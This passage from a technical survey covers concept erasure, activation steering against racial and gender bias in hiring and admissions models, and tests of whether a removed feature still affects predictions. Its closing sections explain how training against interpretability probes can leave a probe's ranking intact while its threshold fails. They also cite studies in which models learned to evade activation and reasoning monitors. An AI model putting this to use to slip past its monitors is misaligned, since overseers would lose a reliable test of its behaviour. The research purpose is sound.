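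Erasure has a large effect when a model depends heavily on the erased information. Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every block of the seven-billion-weight LLaMA model. Its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. An older erasure method that ignores correlations between activations raised the error to 3.24. Both methods removed the linear information, so the extra error probably reflects damage to other features. The change in behaviour after erasure can therefore overstate how much a model used a feature, and it can also understate it when other clues take the feature's place.

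A network can also stop using a feature without losing information about it. In *Hidden not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained a small network to compress 16 features into four numbers and reconstruct them. They then penalized the output for one feature, B, while keeping the compression fixed. The AUC for detecting B from that output fell from 0.853 to 0.504, but restoring a single constant in the output layer brought it back to 0.820. The four numbers still encoded B, but the output's threshold was suppressing it.

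When Samanta and colleagues also let training change the compression, restoring the constant no longer helped, and the AUC of a linear probe on the four numbers fell to 0.511. More flexible predictors could still detect some information about B.

If a probe can't recover a feature, that is evidence that the information has been removed, but a different kind of predictor might still recover it. To show that the model no longer uses the feature, researchers have to change the feature in the input and observe the output. They need this test when they use a penalty, or when they use erasure to correct predictions.

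### The cost when the feature is correlated with the task

If a feature is correlated with the right answer, removing everything that predicts the feature also removes evidence about the answer. The 2020 INLP experiments measured this on tweets labelled for sentiment and for the writer's dialect, which served as a stand-in for race. When the dialects were evenly spread over happy and sad tweets, INLP lowered sentiment accuracy from 76% to 75%. When 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad ones were in African American English, INLP lowered accuracy from 84% to 67% and reduced the gap in true-positive rate between dialects from 0.45 to 0.15.

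He and colleagues show why linear erasure has this drawback. Their task was to detect a collapsed lung in 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand, and the feature to erase was a chest drain. About 88% of images with a drain showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of images without one. Suppose a linear score averages 1 for collapsed lungs and 0 for healthy ones, whether or not there is a drain. It then averages 0.88 among patients with a drain and 0.11 among the others. LEACE makes these averages equal, for example by lowering the score of every patient with a drain by 0.77. Patients with both a collapsed lung and a drain then average 0.23, not far above healthy patients without a drain.

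More generally, He and colleagues prove that when the feature and the task label are correlated, erased activations can't keep a linear task signal without also revealing the feature among examples with the same label. In the experiment, LEACE lowered the AUC of a linear classifier for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731, and treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones. The best predictor tested could also still detect drains among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUC of 0.771 compared with 0.870 before erasure. A small neural network lost little diagnostic accuracy (0.918 to 0.897), because LEACE mostly hides the task signal from linear predictors rather than removing it.

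*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) proposes a projection, SPLINCE, that gives the same guarantee as LEACE but also preserves the covariance between activations and the task label. On the X-rays, retrained linear classifiers performed almost the same after either method. The conflict arises because both methods require equal averages over the whole population.

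He and colleagues therefore proposed a variant, TC-LEACE, that equalizes the average activations of patients with and without drains separately within each diagnosis. This requirement is a linear version of equalized odds, whereas that of LEACE corresponds to demographic parity. TC-LEACE raised the linear AUC for collapsed lungs to 0.865 and left drains about as detectable within a diagnosis as LEACE did (0.767). It also needs task labels and enough examples of every combination of drain and diagnosis, but only about 100 images of drains without a collapsed lung were available for fitting it. On the portraits, where most pairs of attributes were weakly correlated, its advantage was small and not statistically significant overall.

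Erasure can also damage features that are statistically unrelated to the erased one. In Samanta and colleagues' network, features A and B pointed in opposite directions along the same line. Applying LEACE to B removed that line, which raised the average squared error for A from 0.020 to 0.044.

### SHIFT and the choice of components

When a feature and the task label match in every example, LEACE can't separate them. If every nurse in the training set is a woman and every professor is a man, equalizing the average representations of women and men also equalizes those of nurses and professors. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) addresses this case with SHIFT, which uses human judgement instead of the labels.

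*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* describes the SHIFT procedure. The developer takes a classifier built on a language model and uses an attribution method based on integrated gradients to find the sparse autoencoder components that most affect its accuracy. A person inspects these components and decides which are irrelevant to the task. The developer then ablates those, removing their contribution to the activations, and may retrain the classifier. Unlike LEACE, SHIFT starts from the components the classifier uses, but it doesn't guarantee that the unwanted information is gone.

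Marks and colleagues trained a linear classifier on activations from Pythia-70M, a small language model, using only female nurses and male professors. The classifier was 63% accurate on test data in which gender and profession were unrelated. Ablating 55 components raised accuracy to 88.5%, and retraining raised it to 93%, matching a classifier trained on balanced data.

According to the same post, this task is too simple to show the value of sparse autoencoders, because gender appears in individual words. Ablating only the ten components at the model's input, where the activations represent single words, gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% for the worst-performing group. Ablating the other 45 gave 84% overall but only 58.5% for the worst group. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mr." from the training texts gave 93.7% accuracy with a classifier on an early layer. On the layer that Marks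 and colleagues used, however, deletion gave only 86.5%, which was lower than SHIFT with retraining.

Someone replying in the comments accepts that word deletion is a strong alternative, but points out that the experiment still showed SHIFT removes enough information to stop the classifier from relearning the gender rule. SHIFT can also expose a spurious feature that nobody had noticed, whereas developers can only delete words for features they already know about. The commenter still sees only very weak evidence that SHIFT would succeed where word deletion fails.

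Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, examined sparse autoencoders for Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and topic. Most components responded to only one of these concepts, but each concept was spread over many components, and predicting it well generally took about ten. Changing the component most closely associated with a concept often affected other concepts too. Ablating only the components with obvious labels may therefore leave part of the unwanted feature in place and disturb something the task needs.

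## Activation steering

Unlike concept erasure, activation steering can leave traces of the unwanted feature in the activations, as long as those traces don't affect the output. The concept direction h usually comes from contrasting examples, such as the same job application with names that suggest different races.

### Shifting and resetting the activations

A fixed shift adds the same vector for every input:

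a′ = a + αh

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. A reset instead moves the component along h to a chosen value b:

a′ = a + (b − v · a)v

where v is h scaled to length 1. With b = 0 this is an ordinary projection. P-ClArC, the projection for image classifiers, is a reset to the average level in images without the feature. For a protected attribute, neither group is the obvious standard, so b is often the midpoint between the two groups' averages.

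Suppose a hiring model has two activations. The first depends on the applicant's group and averages 4 in group A and 2 in group B. The second measures qualifications. The model adds the two activations and invites every applicant with a total above 3.5. The table shows what happens to two equally qualified applicants.

| Correction | Applicant from A | Applicant from B | Totals | Invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
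| None | (4.5, 1) | (1.8, 1) | 5.5 and 2.8 | A only |
| Fixed shift of +1 | (5.5, 1) | (2.8, 1) | 6.5 and 3.8 | both |
| Reset to the midpoint, 3 | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | 4 and 4 | both |
| Reset to 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | neither |

With the fixed shift, the model invites both applicants, but their totals still differ by 2.7. If both had qualifications of 0.5, the model would again invite only the applicant from group A. Shifting the groups in opposite directions would close the average gap, but the developer would have to know each applicant's group. Resetting to zero treats the applicants equally, but the model rejects both because the threshold suits activations around 3.

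*Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) also argues that a uniform shift can correct some inputs too much and others too little. Its method scales the shift by each input's own component along the steering vector v, adding λ(v · a)v to the activation a. Setting λ = −1 removes the component.

### Why a fixed shift is a change in the bias term

A linear layer computes Wz + c, where z is its input, W its weight matrix and c its bias term, a constant vector. With a fixed shift, the output becomes

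Wz + c + αh = Wz + (c + αh)

so changing the bias term from c to c + αh has the same effect. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trains vectors of this kind, one for each layer's output. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, state that the weights cannot absorb a constant shift. This is true of the weight matrix, but a layer with a bias term can absorb it.

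The equivalence holds only if the shift applies to every token and at the point where the layer adds its bias. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) shows that a bias deeper inside a block, before a nonlinear function, has a different effect and receives different gradients in training.

For a reset, the output becomes

(W − vvᵀW)z + c − (v · c)v + bv

The weight matrix changes too, so the size of the correction depends on the input. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) describes the simplest LoRA update as a steering vector whose coefficient depends on the input. The change −vvᵀW has this form.

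If the later layers are linear, a fixed shift does not change how sensitive the output is to the feature. A reset reduces the sensitivity along v to zero, which the RR-ClArC penalty aims to do through training.

### Race in admissions and hiring decisions

In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) tested resets on two small language models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. The models read short invented profiles, in which only the name suggested a race, and decided whether to admit the student or hire the applicant. The bias score, which runs from 0 to 50, is the standard deviation of the decisions on a profile across Asian, Black, Latino and White names, averaged over profiles.

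Nguyen and Tan looked for a subspace spanned by several directions instead of a single direction. They replaced the part of an activation inside the subspace with the same part from another applicant's prompt, and trained the subspace until the decision matched the one the model would make with the names swapped. In Gemma, a subspace with 500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions achieved this for about 85% of test pairs. They then either set each applicant's component in the subspace to the average over all races or projected it out. Both corrections act on one layer at the last token of the prompt.

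| Gemma 2B | Bias score | Acceptance, Black names, % | Acceptance, White names, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, no correction | 13.5 | 49.8 | 62.0 |
| Admissions, averaging | 5.8 | 62.8 | 57.5 |
| Admissions, projection | 2.6 | 63.8 | 62.3 |
| Admissions, random projection | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hiring, no correction | 8.6 | 62.0 | 69.5 |
| Hiring, averaging | 5.3 | 67.5 | 66.0 |
| Hiring, projection | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

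A bias score of zero can mean the model rejects everyone, as it did after projection in the hiring task. A plain prompt not to discriminate raised the admissions score to 19.6, and most other wordings caused the same problem as projection by making Gemma reject nearly all applicants. Averaging the whole activation, not just the race subspace, lowered the admissions score only to 11.9, which is evidence that the subspace mattered.

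The results for LLaMA were worse. Averaging lowered its admissions score from 14.2 to 9.6, partly by reversing which races it favoured, but raised its hiring score from 26.8 to 37.8.

Nguyen and Tan also tested whether a subspace found on one task works on another. Averaging in Gemma's admissions subspace lowered the hiring score from 7.3 to 2.7, which they count as a success. But projecting out a random subspace in the same test lowered it to 4.0 with a similar acceptance rate, so much of the improvement may have had little to do with race. The correction failed when the admissions profile was presented as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, and acceptance fell from 41% to 4%. A subspace found on lists worked on paragraphs, lowering the score from 10.9 to 6.4. None of LLaMA's subspaces transferred usefully.

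### Résumés with realistic context

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had much better results with directions from another task. They computed one direction for race and one for gender from short synthetic scenarios, then tested the correction on real résumés from information technology workers. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between copies of the same résumé with different names and pronouns.

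The researchers compared the correction with four instructions against bias. With these instructions alone, four open models showed racial gaps of less than 2 points on a simple prompt. When they added a description of the employer from its careers page, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. Whenever gaps appeared, they favoured Black and female candidates. Commercial models developed gaps too, but their written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

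At every layer and token, the correction sets the activations along both directions to the midpoint between the groups. Before computing each direction, Karvonen and Marks divided each entry of the activations by its standard deviation, which reduced the damage to general ability in the Gemma-3 models. The correction usually brought the gaps below 1 point and always below 2.5. The table shows its effect on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and on the share of candidates each model accepted when the prompt included realistic context.

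| Model | MMLU before, % | MMLU after, % | Acceptance before, % | Acceptance after, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9 | 79.8 | 39.7 | 32.9 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7 | 75.2 | 79.6 | 79.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3 | 76.2 | 83.1 | 86.7 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2 | 69.5 | 53.5 | 67.0 |

Removing bias can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise in acceptance in Gemma-3 12B, although Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to it. The racial gap was at most 11 points and the gender gaps were generally smaller, so even treating every candidate like the most favoured group should have raised the average by less than 13.5 points. On the simple prompt, where there was little bias to remove, acceptance changed by at most 1.8 points.

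Resetting the directions to zero instead of the midpoint stopped the Gemma-3 models from giving valid answers. Similarly, the projection made Gemma 2B reject every job applicant.

The researchers also tested the correction on a proxy for race. They replaced the names on the résumés with membership of an alumni network, either at a historically Black college or at a mostly White one nearby. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the correction reduced this gap even though the race direction came from scenarios that didn't include these colleges.

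The two studies differ in too many ways to show why one correction transferred and the other often didn't. Karvonen and Marks used larger models and corrected one direction per attribute instead of 500 dimensions, at every token instead of only the last. Correcting only the last token leaves the name available at earlier positions, where later layers can read it again. However, Karvonen and Marks report no test with random directions, and in Gemma 2B random directions sometimes reduced bias too.

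Steering along a race direction can also change decisions in a model that treats racial groups equally. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma-3-12B pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the name, and found no racial gap in approvals. Adding the difference between the groups' activations at middle layers reversed nearly all decisions when steering one way but few when steering the other. In Qwen2.5 the asymmetry was the opposite. However, they multiplied the difference by 5 to 40. Swapping the names produces the unmultiplied difference and creates no gap, so the reversals show that the model can respond to the race direction under unusual conditions, not that it normally uses it.

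### Steering with sparse components

A sparse autoencoder gives each component i an activation zᵢ and a direction dᵢ. Steering sets the component to a chosen value k:

a′ = a + (k − zᵢ)dᵢ

With k = 0, inputs on which the component is inactive don't change, but a projection can change every input, so Bareeva and colleagues had to make theirs conditional.

*SteerRM* (2026) applies activation steering to reward models, which score a language model's responses during preference training. It creates pairs of responses that differ only in format or style, finds the components that respond to the difference, and suppresses them when the reward model runs. The method needs no retraining, but it needs components that match the unwanted feature. Tripathy and Buckmann could not trace the racial difference in their models to particular components.

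Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, look for groups of components across layers. They use a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse network that takes the input of each feed-forward layer and predicts the outputs of that layer and later ones. They then build a concept circuit from it, which is a graph of the components that contribute to a prediction and their effects on one another.

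Chen and colleagues tested their method on CLIP-ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, with a linear classifier on top. The dataset was Waterbirds, in which waterbirds usually appear in front of water and landbirds in front of land. They built one circuit from training images with water backgrounds and another from those with land backgrounds. They assumed that components in both circuits represent the bird and that components in only one represent the background. While the model ran, they set the background components to their average values.

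| Correction | Landbirds on land, % | Waterbirds on land, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 48 |
| SpLiCE, concepts chosen by hand | 97 | 60 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99 | 53 |
| BatchTopK sparse autoencoder | 97 | 56 |
| Random components | 100 | 22 |
| Concept circuit | 95 | 71 |

The concept circuit did best on waterbirds, and the poor result for random components shows that the choice of components mattered. But both groups of test images have land backgrounds. A correction that made the model answer "waterbird" more often would also raise accuracy on waterbirds and lower it on landbirds. Accuracy on landbirds in front of water would help rule this out, but Chen and colleagues don't report it. They acknowledge that transcoders capture attention only indirectly.

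### When less awareness of race means more bias

Suppressing a feature can also remove information that the model uses to avoid biased answers. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with the aligned version, which was trained further to be helpful and safe. In explicit prompts, they asked whether the model agreed that, for example, black is related to "revolver". In implicit prompts, they asked it to match the words "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet".

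Alignment lowered the share of biased answers to explicit prompts from 49.6% to 8.1%. On implicit prompts, where random matching would give 50%, the share rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. When the researchers replaced the colour words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the share was 38.5%. They suggest that the aligned model treats "black" as a colour when the context is ambiguous, so the safety behaviour it learned for race doesn't apply. Tests of the activations in the eight-billion-weight version support this explanation.

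Sun and colleagues tested the explanation by making the smaller aligned model represent the words as racial terms. They replaced the words' activations with those from the phrase "Race: black and white", which lowered implicit bias from 97.3% to 71.2%. The replacement worked best in early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18. Fine-tuning with LoRA on 431 examples that treat the words as racial terms lowered implicit bias to 42.4%. Many of those examples may also have taught the model to discuss discrimination, so the activation experiment is the cleaner test of awareness.

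Fine-tuning only the early layers also reduced explicit bias, from 61.1% to 11.5%. The share of responses that did not answer the question rose from 0.7% to 3.7%. When fine-tuning included later layers, that share rose to about 17%.

These experiments added a racial meaning, so they don't directly show that suppressing race increases bias. Karvonen and Marks found that suppressing race reduced bias in hiring decisions, where names made race clear. The results are compatible, because a model may need to represent race to recognize a stereotype but not to judge a résumé. A developer who suppresses race should also test the model on tasks that require it to recognize racial bias. The seriousness of the word associations is partly a matter of judgement, because Sun and colleagues count an answer as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial.

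### Comparison with weight edits

Steering is easy to reverse, because the model returns to its original behavior when the developer stops changing the activations. Reversing a weight edit requires a record of the old weights or of the change. Without that record, the developer cannot recover W from W − vvᵀW, because the edited matrix no longer contains the removed component.

A weight edit adds no computation when the model runs, and a reset adds very little. For d activations, a reset takes about 4d arithmetic operations per token, while multiplying by a d × d weight matrix takes about 2d². At Gemma 2B's size, the reset takes about 0.1% as many operations as one such multiplication. Steering with sparse components takes more computation because a second network has to run as well.

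Steering also requires control of the system that runs the model. Karvonen and Marks steered only open models, since outsiders can't change the activations of a commercial model such as GPT-4o. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run them without the steering step, whereas a weight edit is part of the published file. Folding a projection into the weights keeps the simplicity of steering and makes the change part of that file. A midpoint reset is harder to fold in when the directions differ between layers, as they do in Karvonen and Marks's method, because skip connections carry earlier activations past the edited weights.

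These differences in reversibility, computation and control follow from how the methods work, and the studies above did not measure them. Glass and colleagues measured how later fine-tuning affects steering folded into the weights, though not for a protected attribute. One of their edits strengthened a direction for brief answers in five language models with 3 to 14 billion weights, shortening the average answer from 108 to 61 tokens. The average was 69 tokens after supervised fine-tuning on general instructions and 59 after reinforcement learning on human preferences.

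Individual results varied widely around the averages. In SOLAR-10.7B, supervised fine-tuning lengthened answers from 72 to 128 tokens, about their original length. Yet across all experiments, which included a second behaviour, fine-tuning reversed on average only 0.4% of the edit's change to the weights. The old behaviour can therefore return by another route while the edit stays in place, much as misalignment returned in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiments with a penalty.

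Glass and colleagues did not test steering a fine-tuned model at run time. A developer can keep applying the steering after fine-tuning, but the old direction may work less well, as Bhalla and colleagues found with their refusal direction.

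## Testing whether the influence has gone

A low penalty is weak evidence that a correction has worked, because training optimized the penalty directly. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. There are three reasons the penalty can fall while the influence remains, and each requires different tests.

| What went wrong | Example | Tests that can detect it |
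|---|---|---|
| The measure was poor | The output has levelled off, so its slope is zero | Change the feature in the input; use a different attribution method |
| The representation moved | The network encodes the feature along a new direction | Change the feature in the input; train a new probe |
| Another feature took over | Marital status stands in for sex | Compare accuracy and outcomes across groups |

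No single test is enough. For example, changing only an applicant's sex won't reveal that marital status has taken its place.

### Changing only the unwanted feature

The most direct test has four steps:

1. Take examples that played no part in training or in the choice of λ.
2. Make a copy of each one in which only the unwanted feature differs, for example by swapping the side-marker on an X-ray.
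3. Check that nothing else has changed.
4. Run both versions through the network, count the pairs in which the predicted class changes, and record how much the score changes.

The third step can take the most work. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) replaced the backgrounds of photographs and discarded any pair of original and edited images whose pixels outside the edited area differed by more than one brightness level out of 255 on average. They also required the main object to be nearly identical in both versions, as measured by a separate vision network. They then inspected 100 pairs from each editing procedure and revised the procedure if more than five had visible faults.

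The developer should run the same pairs through the uncorrected network. If few of its predictions change either, the pairs are a poor test of the correction. The developer should also count changes pair by pair, because if 15 predictions change from healthy to sick and 15 from sick to healthy, the overall share of sick predictions stays the same.

Suppose that no prediction changes in 300 independent pairs. If the true rate of change is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

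p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

so the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. For n pairs without a change, the bound is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 pairs. If one prediction in 300 changes, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

Edited versions of the same X-ray tend to give the same result, so ten versions of each of 30 X-rays provide less evidence than 300 independent pairs. The bound also applies only to pairs like those tested. Swapping 300 metal tokens from one hospital provides no bound for tokens of a different design, or for the many other clues to which hospital an X-ray came from.

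A prediction can also stay the same while the feature still affects the score. If the network diagnoses pneumonia at any score above 0.5, a swap that lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.6 doesn't change the diagnosis. The same swap could change it for a patient whose other evidence is weaker, so the developer should record the scores too.

### Verifying shortcuts in text classifiers

Changing one feature is harder in text because removing a word often changes the meaning. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates these changes with language models. Its main task is MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a classifier decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

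A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as a negation in the second sentence. It writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any text. The pipeline keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data, then checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often on texts that contain the pattern but have a different correct label.

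For each remaining pattern, GPT-4o makes small edits meant to remove it without changing the correct answer. The pattern's program checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the correct answer is unchanged. Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as a shortcut if removing it lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than three percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

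They tested ten patterns on MNLI and confirmed nine in BERT but only six in RoBERTa. RoBERTa did not depend on three patterns associated with contradiction that BERT used. Another pattern combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It had an odds ratio of 10, so it multiplied the odds of its associated label by ten, but they could not confirm it in either network. A strong correlation in the training data therefore doesn't show that a network uses the feature.

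In two sets of film reviews, five and eight sentiment words respectively occurred often enough to test, and the pipeline confirmed none of them. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because sentiment words are part of what the task measures. An edit to a review that preserves its sentiment has to leave other words that express it, so the output of a classifier that reads the whole review should change little. This check used only one network and one training run.

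The edits can introduce errors. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct answer. If the other six changed it, they could lower the average probability by as much as six points, twice the threshold for confirming a shortcut, so effects close to the threshold are uncertain. The edits also remove co-occurring patterns together, so the measured drop is an upper limit on each pattern's contribution. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, all ten patterns passed this joint test in BERT, but only nine passed when the edits removed one pattern at a time.

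### Comparing accuracy across groups

Comparing groups of real examples can reveal that a model relies on a proxy for the unwanted feature. Pairs that differ only in that feature can't, because the proxy is the same in both examples. A developer should report accuracy on a clean test set, which lacks the feature, and on a biased one, where the feature is present and misleading. If every example has some version of the feature, as every photo of a bird has a background, the developer can group the test data by feature and label and report the group with the lowest accuracy.

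Average accuracy can hide a severe failure. If a network correctly classifies 98% of birds photographed against their usual background and 40% of those photographed against other backgrounds, and 95% of the photographs show the usual background, its average accuracy is 95.1%. However, the worst group is often small, so its measured accuracy is imprecise. With 50 examples and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is about four percentage points.

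A feature can still affect predictions after worst-group accuracy rises. Wang and Lu measured worst-group accuracy and the background's influence on Waterbirds, using three standard corrections that don't involve interpretability. Group DRO trains on the group with the highest loss, JTT gives more weight to examples that a first network got wrong, and DFR retrains the last layer on balanced data. The researchers made a reference copy of each photograph with a different background. The remaining influence in the table is the corrected prediction's distance from the reference prediction, divided by the original prediction's distance from the reference prediction. It should be zero if the original background no longer has any influence.

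| Correction | Average accuracy, % | Worst-group accuracy, % | Remaining influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8 | 75.8 | 0.89 |
| Group DRO | 95.0 | 91.0 | 0.64 |
| JTT | 95.5 | 88.2 | 0.68 |
| DFR | 96.1 | 89.8 | 0.61 |
| Evidence Reset | 96.3 | 93.8 | 0.14 |

The standard corrections raised worst-group accuracy by 12 to 15 points but removed less than a third of the measured influence. The exact influence values are hard to interpret. An uncorrected network should score 1 by the stated definition, but Wang and Lu report 0.89. Their reference copies also replace land with water and water with land, so each copy still has a background that can mislead or help the network. When a prediction moves towards the reference, the new background's influence may simply have replaced the old one's.

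Evidence Reset, Wang and Lu's own method, uses a second network to replace the activations at the background's location while the classifier runs, leaving the classifier's weights unchanged. Wang and Lu trained it to match the reference predictions, so its low score is weaker evidence than it seems. Its worst-group accuracy is better evidence that it helped.

### Why removing a cue inside the network can fail

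Wang and Lu also investigated why a cue can keep its influence after a correction removes it from its original location. They ran an ordinary classifier on each photograph and on its reference copy. Then, at one layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the reference copy and let the remaining layers finish the prediction. The measure of success was

W = (original score − score after replacement) / (original score − score for the reference copy)

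W is 1 if the replacement has the same effect as changing the photograph itself, and 0 if it has no effect. The test included only photographs in which changing the background lowered the score for the predicted class by at least 0.5, so the results describe cases where the classifier relied on the background.

At some depth, W usually fell to 0.2 or less and stayed there for at least three of the layers tested. On Waterbirds, this happened for 91% of the pairs in ResNet-50 and 93% in the transformer ViT-B/16, typically about 60% of the way through the network. By then the cue had affected activations at other locations, so replacing the activations at its original location came too late. On UrbanCars, a set of composite photographs of cars, the shares were 86% and 89%.

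Some of this effect follows from the design. A vision transformer usually makes its prediction from a class token, a vector that collects information from the whole image, and the researchers never replaced this token. Replacing the image patches in the last layers can therefore have little effect. Even so, a correction limited to the marked region of a late layer can leave most of a cue's influence in place.

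### Using another attribution method and a new probe

As a further quick check, the developer can apply an attribution method that was not in the loss to the same examples before and after the correction, and compare how much of the prediction it assigns to the feature. In the earlier portrait experiment, the penalized sensitivity fell to zero while another attribution method still assigned 21.3% of the relevance to the collar. Methods that work in similar ways can share a weakness, so agreement between two gradient methods is less convincing than agreement between one of them and a test that changes the image itself.

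To find out whether a representation has moved, the developer collects activations from the edited network on new examples, trains a new probe on some of them, and tests both the new probe and the original one on the rest. If the original probe fails and the new one succeeds, the feature is still readable but its representation has changed. Repeating the test at several layers and with a nonlinear probe makes the search more thorough. If any of these probes succeeds, the information is still present, but the network may have stopped using it.

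Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, compared old and new probes after training against a probe's score. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, a language model with a billion weights, on 10,000 toxic online comments. The aim was to learn from the comments without picking up their toxicity. Toxicity here is a property of the model's own answers, not an unwanted input, but the problem of testing is the same. Their loss was

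total loss = language-modelling loss + λ · p(a)

where p(a) is the probability of toxicity that a frozen linear probe computes from the average activations of one layer. The table includes probes trained beforehand but never used in the loss (held-out) and probes trained afterwards on the fine-tuned model (retrained).

| Fine-tuning | Toxic answers, % | AUC, probes in the loss | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
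|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 38 | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| One probe | 35 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Ten probes | 35 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The original probe became slightly less accurate when the loss included it, and a retrained probe regained the lost accuracy. Wehner and Fritz take this as a sign that toxicity could still be read along slightly different directions. But the differences are small and come from a single run.

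The penalty also did little to reduce toxicity. Fine-tuning raised the share of toxic answers from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it, a difference of three answers on 100 test prompts. In a separate comparison, raising λ from 1 to 1,000 brought no consistent improvement.

An AUC can stay high even when a monitor stops working at its old threshold. Suppose a probe gives two toxic answers scores of 0.9 and 0.6 and a harmless answer 0.3, and training lowers these scores to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The ranking is still perfect, so the AUC is still 1, but a monitor that flags scores above 0.5 now misses both toxic answers. Wehner and Fritz think something like this happened in their experiment and that a lower threshold would restore much of the accuracy.

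Each of their ten probes learned from a different set of 500 examples, and the average cosine similarity between the probes' directions was only 0.25. A penalty along one direction can therefore leave toxicity readable along others.

The probe remained more accurate when Wehner and Fritz used it to select training data. The original model wrote five answers to each prompt, and the probe picked the least and most toxic. They then trained the model to prefer the least toxic answer, without passing gradients through the probe. This lowered toxicity from 23% to 14%, and retrained probes had an AUC of 0.926. When a separate text classifier selected the answers, toxicity fell further, to 11%, but retrained probes reached only 0.770. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preferring answers by their probe scores makes the model more likely to keep the features the probe reads. They can't tell whether the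 training removed toxic reasoning or only toxic answers.

### Checking unrelated abilities and other shortcuts

A correction can appear successful because it has damaged the whole network, so the tests should include tasks that don't involve the unwanted feature. When Ravuru and Srivastava applied LEACE to BERT along the directions of the confirmed patterns, accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples fell by about 15 points. Another method trained BERT alongside a small model that received only the patterns. With this method, BERT lost at most 1.2 points on the ordinary examples and gained 12.6 on HANS, a test set in which words shared between the two sentences are often misleading.

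Removing an unwanted influence can also weaken related abilities. On CivilComments, the same general approach made BERT more accurate on harmless comments than a version that targeted single words, but less accurate on toxic ones. This was true for each of the eight identity groups. Counting only false alarms would therefore have made the classifier that missed more abuse look better.

Correcting one shortcut can increase reliance on another, so the developer should test each known shortcut alone and in combination. The UrbanCars dataset allows this because it has two shortcuts, the background and an object beside the car, which each match the type of car in 95% of the training images. Group DRO, JTT and DFR reached only 65% to 69% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, compared with 88% to 91% on Waterbirds. A method designed for several shortcuts reached 72% on UrbanCars.

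An automated search can add shortcuts to the list. On CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava's pipeline found patterns covering six of the eight labelled identities. It also found derogatory language, interjections and frequent use of "you", which the identity labels don't cover. The pipeline can find only patterns that a short program can detect, so it would miss an unwanted feature such as a writer's style.

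If a developer uses any of these tests to choose λ, the layer or the length of training, that test becomes another optimization target. At least one test should remain unused until the developer has made all these choices.

### The dispute over training on interpretability measures

The same concern has led to a dispute about language models. Wehner and Fritz note that critics call training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". They want to reserve these tools for testing, especially for behaviour such as deception that is hard to detect from a model's answers. Training against a monitor rewards a model for behaving well, but it also rewards bad behaviour that the monitor misses, so the monitor could stop working as a test without the developer noticing. Some critics also fear that AI companies will use any useful technique of this kind until somebody proves it harmful.

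Experiments support the concern but do not settle it. Wehner and Fritz cite studies in which models learned to evade monitors of their activations or written reasoning, and one in which training with a lie detector produced either honesty or evasion, depending on the training setup.

One argument for studying the technique is that every training signal measures what developers want imperfectly. Developers already accept that training on a model's answers can teach it to satisfy the measure without behaving as intended. Whether training on activations is worse is an empirical question. Interpretability also includes many methods, and training that defeats one may leave others intact. It is also unclear whether interpretability is reliable enough to serve as the final test that critics want to protect.

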